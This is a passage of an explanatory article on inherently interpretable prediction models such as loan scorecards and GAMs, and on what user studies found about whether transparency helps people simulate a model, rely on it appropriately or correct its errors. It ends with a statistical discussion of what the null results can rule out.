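# What null user-study results mean for the case for inherently interpretable models

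## What are inherently interpretable models, and what are they supposed to do for people?

An inherently interpretable model, also called a transparent model, is a prediction model that a person can read and check directly, such as a short list of points to add up, a few if-then rules, a small decision tree, or a sum of curves with one curve per input. People made such models by hand long before machine learning (a points system for parole dates from 1928), and algorithms now fit them to data. Black-box models, by contrast, have workings that are secret or too complex to follow. Supporters want transparent models wherever a prediction could deprive someone of a loan, a treatment or their liberty, because they believe people can do things with a readable model that they cannot do with an unreadable one. Some of the benefits they hoped for have not appeared in experiments.

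### A loan score worked by hand

Suppose a lender wants to estimate the chance that an applicant will default. The card below is invented, but it copies the layout of a re-arrest score in the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018).

| Line | Condition | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed a debt payment in the past 12 months | +2 |
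| 2 | Debt payments above 40% of income | +1 |
| 3 | Credit history shorter than two years | +1 |
| 4 | Three or more other loan applications in the past six months | +1 |
| 5 | Same employer for five years or more | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of default | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% |

One applicant missed a payment in the spring (2 points) and spends 45% of her income on debt (1 point). She has held credit for nine years and made one other application (no points for either), and she has worked for the same firm for six years (−1). Her total is 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 1 = 2, which the second table converts to a risk of 26.9%. If the lender refuses everyone at 2 or above, she gets no loan. Anyone holding the card can see what would have changed the answer. She would have scored 1 and received the loan if her debt payments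 had been under 40% of her income. If the missed payment was the bank's bookkeeping error, she should have scored 0.

An algorithm can choose both the lines on the card and their points. It searches over whole-number points between −10 and 10 for the card that minimises prediction error on past loans plus a penalty, λ, for every line. If the error is the share of past cases that the card gets wrong, λ = 0.01 means that an extra line is added only if it cuts that share by at least one percentage point. The search is computationally hard, and the obvious shortcut of fitting an ordinary regression and rounding its weights can go badly wrong. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two weights above 5 followed by a long row of weights around 0.3 or less. Rounding turns the whole row to zero, although together those inputs may have held much of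 the predictive information.

The card is a simple member of a larger family, the generalized additive model, or GAM:

g(E[y]) = b + f1(x1) + ... + fp(xp)

Here y is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 if not, so E[y], its expected value, is the probability of default. The x's are the p inputs. Each function f turns one input into one contribution, b is a starting level, and g (the link function) converts the probability to a scale on which the contributions add up. For the loan card, g is the logarithm of the odds, b is −3, and the contributions are the points. The applicant's total is −3 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and a log-odds of −1 is a probability of 1/(1 + e), or 26.9% again.

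A fuller GAM would replace the jump at 40% of income with a curve that rises with debt, and a reader could plot and inspect that curve on its own. Some GAMs also allow a few terms that combine two inputs, and a reader can view each of these terms as a heatmap. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used GAM that builds its curves from many small decision trees, allows such terms.

### Black boxes, explanations and Rudin's argument

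A model can be a black box because it is too complicated for people to understand, as when a bank combines thousands of decision trees, or because it is secret, as when the bank buys a simple formula that the vendor won't disclose. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, seems to be a black box only because it is secret. Rudin reads its documentation as describing a model that people could interpret if the company published it.

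The usual way to make sense of a black-box model is a post hoc explanation, which is a separate account, produced after training, of why the model gave an output. Popular tools such as SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. A loan applicant might learn from them that her missed payment counted most, but not how the model combined it with the other inputs.

Rudin objects to this remedy, and her argument has three steps. The first is that a post hoc explanation can misdescribe the model. If it matched the black box everywhere, the lender could throw the black box away and keep the explanation. So it must go wrong somewhere, and an explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, usually without any sign of which those are. Matching the outputs isn't enough anyway. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS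 scores, found that race mattered in the simple model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so an approximation can lean on race even where the original never touches it. (Her point is about the inference. It does not clear COMPAS, whose formula outsiders still cannot check.)

The second step is that a transparent model needs no such account. The applicant's 2 + 1 − 1 is both the explanation and the computation, so the explanation cannot differ from what the model computed.

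Rudin also argues that readable models often predict about as well as black boxes on tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet with a meaningful quantity in each column. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, with its 130-odd factors. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest run by the company FICO, readable models did just as well as black boxes, although FICO had asked entrants for black boxes with explanations. Rudin's theoretical reason for expecting such results is that a finite dataset often permits many different models of nearly equal accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied that set is, the more likely it is to contain a readable model.

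If all three steps hold, there is little reason to use an explained black box for a high-stakes decision, and Rudin and colleagues argue on principle for using an interpretable model where possible. But the first two steps are about how an account relates to a calculation, and their truth doesn't depend on anyone reading the account, so even a perfectly faithful explanation may be no help to a loan officer who has four minutes per file.

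Rudin also makes claims about people. A judge with a transparent score could see at once that it leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, as COMPAS does. Clerks who type 130 entries per form with a 1% error rate will make at least one mistake on more than half of the forms. Both claims are plausible, and the second is close to arithmetic, but arguments about faithfulness cannot establish that the judge will notice the omission or make a better decision as a result.

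Rudin's list does not include making users trust AI, though people often promote transparency for that purpose. The second principle of Rudin and colleagues is that interpretable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself", and that they may equally well produce distrust. A loan officer who notices that the card ignores savings may rightly rely on it less for an applicant with a large deposit. On this view, transparent models should be judged by whether people trust them where they deserve trust, so whether trust rises in an experiment is not evidence for or against them.

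### Six promises and four kinds of reader

"Interpretability" had several meanings well before most of the experiments were run. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) sorted the aims that papers gave for it into trust, insight into causes, robustness in new settings, useful information for a decision-maker, and fairness. One aim can be met without the others. For instance, a good test score can give people confidence that a model is accurate without anybody reading the model.

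Lipton also split transparency into three properties. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, decomposable if each input and parameter has an intuitive meaning, and algorithmically transparent if people understand how the training procedure behaves. The loan card is simulatable, but a GAM with forty curves is at best decomposable.

No type of model has these properties automatically. Lipton pointed out that a very deep tree or a linear model with thousands of inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Koike (2026) similarly objects in *BAM* that GAMs such as EBMs can learn contours for pairs of inputs that are too jagged for a practitioner to check against domain knowledge. Even a weight that looks simple can mislead. In Lipton's example, a model may associate flu vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu depending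 on whether it also includes old age and weak immunity.

So the claim that transparent models "help people" needs to be split into more specific claims. The table lists six promises that supporters make, who would benefit from each, and what observation would support it.

| Promise | Who benefits | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating the model | Anyone who works with its outputs | People who see the model predict its output on new cases better than people who do not |
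| Relying on it appropriately | Decision-makers, and those they decide about | People follow the model more when it is right and less when it is wrong, and their final decisions improve |
| Correcting its errors in single cases | The same | People override more of the model's wrong outputs without overriding more of its right ones |
| Finding faults in the model as a whole | Developers, auditors, regulators; indirectly everyone the model scores | Reviewers find more known or planted faults, or find them sooner, than reviewers of a black box with the usual tools |
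| Checking that it is lawful | Compliance staff, regulators, courts | Reviewers judge correctly, more often or at lower cost, whether the model uses a forbidden input or a stand-in for one |
| Letting affected people contest it | Applicants, patients, defendants | People spot wrong inputs or rules that they can dispute, and appeals reverse more wrong decisions |

Success on one row does not guarantee success on the next. A person can simulate the loan card perfectly and still follow it when it is wrong, because they can know that it will output 26.9% without knowing whether that is a good estimate for this applicant. Contesting a decision requires more. Lipton argued that an explanation useful for this purpose must rest on claims that someone could show to be false, and must come with a way to change the decision if they are. The card meets the first condition because a claim such as a missed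 payment can be checked, but it meets the second only if the lender has an appeals process.

The table uses two distinctions that discussions of transparency often treat as one. The first is between lay people and experts. The second is between case-level use, where someone uses the model's output and perhaps its workings to decide one case, and model-level audit, where someone examines the whole model for faults. All four combinations exist, including experts who use a model to decide a single case and lay people who audit a whole model.

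| | Case-level use | Model-level audit |
|---|---|---|
| Lay person | The applicant checks why the card refused her | A journalist or tenants' group reads the card and asks whether its rules are fair |
| Expert | An experienced loan officer decides whether to override the card for one applicant | A credit-risk analyst checks whether each line's points make sense and whether any line stands in for ethnicity |

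Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguished understanding a model's general patterns from understanding one decision, and treated the user's expertise and available time as separate factors. Someone at a hospital bedside has moments, while someone looking for discrimination may be willing to spend hours. Expertise also differs in kind, since a doctor, a compliance engineer and a machine-learning researcher bring different knowledge to the same model. An experiment in which members of the public judge single cases under time pressure therefore tests only one combination of these factors. Applying its result to an expert analyst who has hours to study the model's general patterns takes a further argument.

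The same paper introduced the field's standard classification of evidence. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task, as when loan officers decide on actual applications with and without the card. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but gives them a simpler task, so volunteers might read the card and predict its output for an imaginary applicant. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher counts the lines on the card, or the branches of the tree, and treats a model with fewer of them as more interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this last kind was most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the type of model, and they asked that the evaluation match the claim.

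Much of the technical literature works with proxies of this kind. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran sixteen transparent methods on 216 datasets. They counted non-zero coefficients and tree nodes, and they acknowledge that they did so because human comprehension is so hard to measure in a standard way. That is a sensible choice for a benchmark, but it means that "interpretable" there describes a model's size and shape, and any benefit to a reader is assumed.

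Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that people need interpretability when a problem can't be fully specified, as when nobody can list every way a system might fail or write down everything that "fair" requires. If someone could write it all down, they could test for it directly and wouldn't need to read the model. So the people who most want transparency often have no good measure of what they want from it.

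### What does transparency cost in accuracy?

Rudin and colleagues argue that the choice between accuracy and interpretability is generally a false dichotomy. Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 support a weaker version of this claim.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), the broadest recent public benchmark, narrowed 1,053 datasets to 51 that represent real prediction tasks on tables. It ranks methods by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point gap means the stronger side should win about ten times for every loss. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report that reuses this benchmark, includes a leaderboard that rates CatBoost, a black box made of many decision trees, at 1,169 and linear models at 949, both after tuning and ensembling. With that gap, CatBoost should beat linear models roughly 78% of the time.

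Elo reflects which method wins but not by how much, so improvability, the other measure in *TabPFN-3* (2026), is more informative. It is the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than a given method's, averaged over datasets. Improvability is 20.6% for CatBoost and 31.0% for the linear models. Comparing these averages is crude, but it suggests that CatBoost's error is about an eighth lower than the linear models', which is not negligible for a lender with a large book of loans.

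Linear models are weak representatives of transparent models, though. When Billa and colleagues compared transparent methods, linear models came near the bottom at predicting a quantity, well behind EBMs and symbolic regression (a search for a short formula that fits the data). On yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, the EBM led slightly and most of the other methods' results overlapped. The paper also cites an earlier study of GAMs, by Kruschel and colleagues, as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off.

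Interpretable models are still less accurate on some data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that GAMs lose accuracy when the outcome depends on several inputs acting jointly, but still rates them as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. They may be becoming less competitive there, because Erickson and colleagues found that tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks, dominate on small datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) reports a new neural network that beat the standard transparent models on nearly all its datasets and tied with logistic regression on one. This is weaker evidence of a gap than it sounds, partly because the network's designers also count it as interpretable, and partly because inventors of a method have reason to tune their own entry hardest, a habit Rudin complained about years earlier.

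Simplifying a model until people can read it may lower its accuracy a little further. Koike restricted every pairwise term to a simple bell-shaped form. The resulting model matched the accuracy of ordinary generalized additive models (GAMs) on six benchmarks, but only approached that of GAMs with unrestricted pairwise terms.

Rudin replies that an analyst on a real project reads the model, notices a problem, repairs the data and fits the model again. Leaderboards can't test this because they keep the data fixed. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from fixing errors that the team found by interpreting results. Her reply is good, but it rests on her experience of particular projects and assumes that people who read transparent models do find faults in them, which is one of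 the six promises.

On tabular data, interpretable models often seem to lose little accuracy and sometimes none, but a lender has to fit both kinds of model to its own records to find out which is true for its loans. Rudin proposed requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. The difference in accuracy affects how much the experiments matter. If the card predicts as well as the black box, the lender loses no accuracy by using it, even if no loan officer ever decides better for having read it. If the card lets through more bad loans, or turns away more people who would have repaid, somebody has to show that one of the six promises justifies the extra errors.

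## What did user studies of transparent models find?

Experiments have tested three of the six promises: that people can simulate a transparent model, that they rely on it appropriately, and that they correct its errors in individual cases. Transparency does help people predict a model's output, provided the model is short. But researchers found no sign that it leads people to follow the model more closely when they should, and in several experiments people who could see a model's workings corrected a gross error less than people who couldn't.

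Much of this evidence comes from one project, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in all. They posted the results in 2018 and published the final version in 2021. They pre-registered all four experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned main analyses before collecting the data.

### Pricing apartments with a clear model or a black box

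The team recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do short tasks, and asked them to price apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment: the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms, the floor area, the days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school.

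Four groups were also given a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight. It was either clear, with visible weights such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, or a black box. A fifth group had no model.

All four versions gave the same prediction for the same ordinary apartment, so only the presentation differed. To arrange this, the researchers copied the weights for bathrooms and floor area from the two-input model into the eight-input one and fitted only the remaining six. Then they picked apartments for which the two models' predictions agreed after rounding to the nearest $100,000. A lender who replaces a black box with a readable scorecard will usually change some predictions as well, which makes it hard to tell whether loan officers are responding to the scorecard's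 form or its accuracy.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the true price of each. They then priced twelve new ones. For each of these, a participant with a model guessed what it would predict, saw what it did predict, and gave a price of their own. The researchers calculated three measures from these answers:

simulation error = |m − g|

deviation = |m − u|

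prediction error = |a − u|

Here m is the model's prediction, g is the participant's guess at that prediction, u is the participant's own estimate of the price, and a is the actual sale price. Suppose the model predicts $1.2 million for an apartment that sold for $1.3 million. If a participant guesses that the model will predict $1 million and then estimates the price at $1.1 million, the simulation error is $200,000, the deviation is $100,000 and the prediction error is $200,000.

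Ten of the twelve apartments had ordinary layouts. These are the averages for them:

| Presentation | Simulation error | Deviation from the model | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two inputs | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Clear, eight inputs | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Black box, two inputs | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Black box, eight inputs | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
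| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

### Simulation improved when the model was short

Participants who saw the clear two-input model guessed its predictions with an average error of $132,000, while the other three groups had average errors of $206,000 to $261,000. Chance is not a credible explanation for that difference (t(994) = −12.06). The t statistic is the difference divided by its standard error (roughly, how much the difference would vary from one sample to another), and in a study this size anything beyond about ±2 counts as statistically significant. The team then repeated the experiment with 750 new people and divided all prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants. The clear two-input group again simulated its model most accurately.

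Participants who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output, worse even than those who saw no weights. The researchers had not predicted this and tested it only after looking at the data, but the same thing happened in the repeat experiment. So seeing inside the model helped people predict its output only when there was little to read, as Lipton's account of simulatability would suggest. Even with two inputs, few participants seem to have calculated the output. A couple of multiplications and additions would have given it to within rounding, but their predictions missed by an average of $132,000, much more than rounding can explain.

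In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) compared three types of model by giving each of 1,000 people a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum that becomes a probability, like the loan card) and a small neural network. All three were fully visible. The tree was a flow chart, and the other two were worksheets that led the participant through every multiplication and addition.

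Participants first worked out the model's yes-or-no output for one case. They then had to judge what the output would be after a small change to that case, this time without a blank worksheet. A coin toss would be right half the time on each task. Slack and colleagues analysed the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and confirmed that they had tried:

| Model | Right on the original case | Right on the changed case | Right on both |
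|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Trees were clearly the easiest for participants. On the original case, participants did not do significantly better with the logistic regression than with the neural network. They did on the changed case, where people with the neural network did no better than guessing. The experiment favored the neural network by using one with only three units in its hidden layer, but simulating it still took some participants more than half an hour.

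Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score. The lawyer may want to check the calculation and then argue about how much the score would change if one entry were different. Fewer than half the participants managed both tasks with a logistic regression. The loan card would probably be easier, because its points are whole numbers and the worksheets used weights such as −0.26. A lawyer would also have real facts about a client, whereas the experiment's inputs were letters with numbers attached.

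Some transparent models are also slower to read than others. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people sets of if-then rules about which foods or medicines would suit an imaginary alien, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew about food or medicine. The researchers varied the length of the rule set, the number of intermediate concepts (combinations of conditions that the rules use as a unit), and how often the same terms came up.

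Adding concepts to the rules could increase response time by around 20 seconds, and making the rules longer could increase it by around 10. Repeated terms added a few seconds at most. Oddly, people took longer with rules that named and defined each concept than with rules that spelled out the conditions in one long line. None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed. The experiment didn't include a black box, so it provides evidence about which transparent models are easier to use, but not about whether transparency itself helps.

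Lage and colleagues also asked "what if" questions, such as whether a recommendation would still be correct if the alien had a different symptom. These matter for the promises about lawfulness and contesting decisions, because someone checking for discrimination similarly asks whether the model would have treated a person of another race the same way. Participants found the "what if" questions hardest. In the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer were a quarter or less of the odds on plain simulation.

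The researchers recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, excluding the others mostly for failing the practice questions. They acknowledge that lay people probably struggled because the tasks were meant for expert users. The results therefore describe people who were already fairly comfortable with logical rules, and a random group of loan applicants might do worse.

Researchers are still studying how people carry out these tasks. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) built a computer model of a person with imperfect memory who picks among several strategies for working through rules or weights. They treat simulating a model as a matter of memory and effort, which fits the finding that people could manage two weights but not eight.

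### Reliance did not change

Simulating a model is mostly useful as a means to another goal. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected that people who understood the clear two-input model would also follow it more closely on ordinary apartments. Following it would have improved their estimates, because the model priced those apartments more accurately than the participants did.

Participants did not follow the clear two-input model significantly more closely than the black-box eight-input model. Their own prices differed from the model's predictions by an average of $155,000 with the clear model and $151,000 with the black-box model (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5). The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the presentation made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05 before they claim an effect. This is a null result, which means the study found no statistically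 significant difference, but that does not by itself show that there was no difference. The repeat with lower prices also produced a null result (p = 0.626).

This comparison changes two things at once, since the clear model also had fewer inputs. It is the right comparison for an organisation thinking of replacing a large unreadable model with a small readable one, but it could in principle hide a benefit of transparency alone. The averages show no sign of such a benefit. Among people with two-input models, those who saw the weights strayed slightly further from the model's predictions on average ($155,000) than those who didn't ($144,000).

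Deviation is also a blunt measure. Someone who ends up close to the model may have moved towards it, or may have agreed with it from the start. For the third experiment the team therefore asked 1,000 new people to price all twelve apartments before they saw any model, and then to revise each price after seeing its prediction. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, a standard measure in research on how people take advice:

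weight of advice = |u2 − u1| / |m − u1|

Weight of advice is (u2 − u1) / (m − u1), where u1 is the participant's first price, m is the model's prediction and u2 is the revised price. Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and moves to $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. Someone who adopts the prediction has a weight of 1. In the first version of their paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found no significant difference between the clear two-input model and the black-box eight-input model in weight of advice (p = 0.205) or in deviation (p = 0.384).

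This experiment had an extra group, who saw the black box's predictions labeled "Human Expert". They followed the supposed expert about as closely as other participants followed the black box. Neither the visible weights nor the belief that a person was giving the advice made a detectable difference to reliance. Perhaps participants judged each number by whether it looked plausible and didn't much care where it came from. If so, the null result may have less to do with transparency than it first appears, because almost any change of presentation might have failed to affect reliance in this task.

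Participants' stated confidence in a model was a poor predictor of how closely they followed it. In the first experiment, they reported more confidence in the clear two-input model than in the black-box eight-input one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but followed the two equally closely. A questionnaire alone would therefore have shown a benefit of transparency. In the second experiment, participants' confidence in the two models did not differ.

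The participants' final prices followed a similar pattern. They were off by $232,000 to $248,000 on average with any of the four models, and by $331,000 with no model. Having a model cut the error by more than a quarter, but its presentation made little difference, since the largest gap between the four groups was about $16,000, or roughly 1% of the average selling price. The group with the clear eight-input model did the worst of the four, as it had when simulating the model, and also followed the model least. Participants in every group would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model's prediction.

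People priced ordinary apartments about as well with the clear two-input model as with either black box. In cases like these, an organisation choosing between equally accurate models could pick the clear one with no measurable loss of accuracy in people's estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues add that accuracy could improve substantially if people are more willing to adopt simple models, since people did much worse with no model, but they did not test whether people are more willing.

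A pilot for the third experiment also suggested a benefit that the main experiments could not detect. Participants guessed an apartment's price, saw the model and its prediction, and then moved on to the next apartment. People with the clear two-input model began to make guesses closer to the model's predictions before seeing them (t(239) = −3.42, p < 0.001). The researchers suspect that these people had learned the model's weights for bathrooms and square footage and were applying them to new apartments.

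A loan officer might learn from the card in the same way that missed payments matter more than the length of a credit history. The team had to remove this effect, because weight of advice only makes sense if the first guesses are independent of the model, so it collected all the first guesses before anyone saw the model. That was the correct decision for the measurement. It also means that the third experiment excluded one of the more plausible ways in which a readable model could help the person using it. (Whether such learning is welcome depends on whether the weights are right.)

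### Correcting a large error

The clear models did worst at helping people correct the model's errors, where supporters might have hoped for the most benefit. The weights showed that adding $350,000 per bathroom would make the model overprice small apartments with many bathrooms, so the researchers ended the test with two such cases, including an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. In the first two experiments, people with clear models stayed closer to the inflated prediction for the invented apartment than people with black boxes did (p = 0.003 and p < 0.001). In the third experiment, where everyone had already priced each apartment unaided, there was no significant gap. The researchers' explanation is that the display of weights drew attention away from the odd layout, and that people who could simulate the model had just guessed an inflated figure themselves,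 which then served as an anchor. A fourth experiment, with 800 new people and only the two-input model, dropped the guessing step and warned half the participants that the apartment was unusual. Without the warning, people priced it at $1.43 million on average with the clear model and $1.32 million with the black box. With the warning, both groups averaged $1.27 million, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.996). The harm is therefore well supported for this task, but a one-line warning removed it, and a lender could add a similar alert to unusual loan files.

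### Experienced staff and a readable algorithm

All the participants so far were members of the public doing a short exercise. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warn that domain experts, data scientists or people in other fields might behave differently. Experienced professionals might use a readable model better, since they know enough to tell a sensible weight from a silly one.

By contrast, a field experiment at a fashion company found that staff sometimes did better with an uninterpretable algorithm. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied employees who decide how many units of each product to send to each store. They compared decisions staff made using an interpretable algorithm with decisions made using an uninterpretable one that they describe as similar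 in performance. When staff felt very uncertain, they accepted more of the uninterpretable algorithm's recommendations and did their job better with it.

In *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, a summary for MIT's business school, Brown identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. The interpretable algorithm was a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. The other was a machine-learning model that used sixteen weeks of data and information about promotions and holidays. Each algorithm supported half of the decisions. Where the two performed similarly, overruling the interpretable one led to more empty shelves, fewer units sold and lower revenue.

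To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made the allocation decisions. They call the main problem "overconfident troubleshooting". When the interpretable algorithm recommended something surprising, the allocators tried to work out where the number had come from, made up a story about what had gone wrong, and overruled it. For example, an allocator might see that the recommendation is an average of three weeks, remember that one of those weeks was rainy, and conclude that the store needs more handbags. Even if the rain did reduce sales, it may be a bad reason to change the order, because the allocator can't tell how much it mattered. The allocators couldn't trace the machine-learning model's recommendations in this way, so they left more of them unchanged.

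This result is a problem for the claim by Rudin and colleagues that interpretable models let users decide whether to trust them. The allocators made that decision case by case. They read the algorithm and withheld their trust when they saw a reason to, and the company sold less as a result.

But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of transparency, because the two algorithms also differed in other ways. The uninterpretable one took account of promotions and holidays, which any allocator knows are important, so staff may have trusted it more because it had more information. They also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it. DeStefano and colleagues call this "social proofing" and include it in their explanation, and Brown quotes the researchers as crediting the combination of peer involvement and an algorithm that staff couldn't interrogate. Nobody knows what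 would have happened if the same colleagues had helped to build the three-week average. The apartment experiments avoid this kind of problem by keeping the predictions identical, but their participants had no experience and little at stake.

The two projects also found opposite mistakes. The lay participants with a clear model adjusted its price too little for a cramped apartment with three bathrooms, while the allocators changed recommendations too much when these were better than their own hunches. More transparency can't be expected to fix both mistakes by pushing reliance in one direction. Both groups lacked a way to tell when the model was likely to be wrong, and a list of weights does not provide one. The lay participants could see the weight on bathrooms but failed to correct for it until they saw a message saying that the apartment was odd, after which they did about as well as anyone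 else.

### A mixed record

"Null results" describes these findings only loosely. The clearest null result is on whether lay people follow a model more closely on ordinary cases when they can see how it works. Transparency did help people simulate a model, but only when the model was short. There are also signs that it hindered people in correcting errors and overruling advice, and a lender who read only that these studies "found no effect" would miss both harms. None of the studies asked participants to examine a whole model for faults.

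| Result | Outcome | Participants | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Simulation | Lay people | The clear two-input model was easier to predict than the other three versions (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, experiments 1 and 2) |
| Gain | Simulation and "what if" questions | Lay people | Decision trees beat logistic regression and a small neural network on both tasks; logistic regression beat the network on "what if" questions only (Slack and colleagues) |
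| Gain, but with no black box for comparison | Speed | Lay people who passed a practice test | People answered faster with shorter rule sets and fewer new concepts (Lage and colleagues) |
| Null | Reliance on ordinary cases | Lay people | No significant difference between the clear two-input model and the black-box eight-input model (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, experiments 1 to 3) |
| Null | Correcting a large error | Lay people who had priced the apartment first, or who saw a warning | No significant difference between clear and black-box models (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, experiment 3 and half of experiment 4) |
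| Harm | Simulation | Lay people | The clear eight-input model was harder to predict than the other versions, in an analysis the team had not planned (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, experiments 1 and 2) |
| Harm | Correcting a large error | Lay people without a warning | People with clear models stayed closer to an inflated price (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, experiments 1, 2 and 4) |
| Harm, but the algorithms also differed in other ways | Accepting advice and doing the job well | Experienced staff | Staff accepted less advice from the interpretable algorithm and performed worse with it under high uncertainty (DeStefano and colleagues) |

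## What can a null result rule out, and what can it not?

A null result can rule out effects large enough for the study to have detected, among the kind of people it tested and on the task it gave them. The apartment experiments show that if lay people follow a short readable model more closely than a long black box when pricing ordinary apartments, the difference is small. But they could not have detected a benefit from repairing a faulty model or refusing to use it, because participants could do neither.

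### From "not significant" to "no effect"

Groups differ by chance even when a treatment does nothing, and these differences tend to be larger when the groups are small. A small study can therefore miss a large effect. A study's power to detect an effect of a given size is the probability that it will produce a significant result if the true effect is that size.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a small pilot to choose the sample size for their first experiment. They aimed for 80% power to detect a gap of at least $50,000 between the clear two-input model and the black-box eight-input model in how far people's prices deviated from the model's. Power of 80% requires a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 so that four samples in five reach it), so they were planning for a standard error of about $18,000. With that standard error, a null result would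 have been weak evidence against benefits smaller than $50,000, which is a third of the average deviation.

The data turned out to be much more precise than the plan. The published averages were $155,000 for the clear model and $151,000 for the black box, with t = 0.67, which is enough to work out a 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences that the data do not reject at the 5% level):

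difference = $155,000 − $151,000 = $4,000

standard error = $4,000 / 0.67 ≈ $6,000

95% interval = $4,000 ± 1.96 × $6,000 ≈ −$8,000 to +$16,000

A positive number means that people strayed further from the clear model, so a benefit of the clear model would be negative. Because the averages are rounded to the nearest thousand, the true interval could be as wide as −$10,000 to +$20,000. Even then, the largest benefit in that interval is about $10,000, on apartments that sold for $1.2 million on average. The p-value alone does not show how precise a null result is. With the planned standard error of $18,000, the same t and p-value of 0.5 would have gone with an interval from −$23,000 to +$47,000.

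Whether $10,000 is negligible is not a statistical question. Someone has to decide on the smallest effect worth having, which for a lender might be the improvement that would pay for retraining its loan officers. Given such a margin, Δ, an equivalence test can check whether the true difference, d, is smaller than the margin in both directions. The usual method is the two one-sided tests procedure:

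t_lower = (d + Δ) / standard error

t_upper = (Δ − d) / standard error

Here d is the observed difference. If both values exceed about 1.645, the researcher can reject, at the 5% level, differences of −Δ or lower and of +Δ or higher. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval lies between −Δ and +Δ. For the apartments, a margin of $25,000 gives 4.8 and 3.5, so the two presentations count as equivalent. A margin of $10,000 gives 2.3 and 1.0, so they fail the test, because the data exclude a $10,000 benefit from the clear model but not a $10,000 harm.

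Researchers should fix the margin before they see the data, since almost any result passes if the margin is wide enough. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported no equivalence test, so these calculations show what their data allow but don't formally establish equivalence.

In their fourth experiment, a warning about the cramped three-bathroom apartment reduced the harm done by visible weights, but the experiment did not show that the warning removed it entirely, even though the p-value among people who saw the warning was 0.996. Without the warning, the gap was $110,000 with a t of 3.65, which implies a standard error of about $30,000. If the warned groups were about as variable, the 95% interval for their gap ran to roughly $60,000 on either side of zero, so half the original harm could have survived. A second odd apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, gives some reason to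 suspect that it did. For that apartment, the warned groups averaged $890,000 with the clear model and $840,000 with the black box (p = 0.101).

### A result hidden by the main comparison

The interval above compares a short clear model with a long black box. The paper's appendix also contains results for transparency alone, and these are not null. In the first experiment, averaging over both lengths of model, people who could see the weights gave prices about $12,000 further from the model's predictions than people who could not (p = 0.016). In the third, their prices were about $12,000 closer (p = 0.041). They also gave the model more weight when they revised their own prices, 0.64 against just under 0.58 (p = 0.001).

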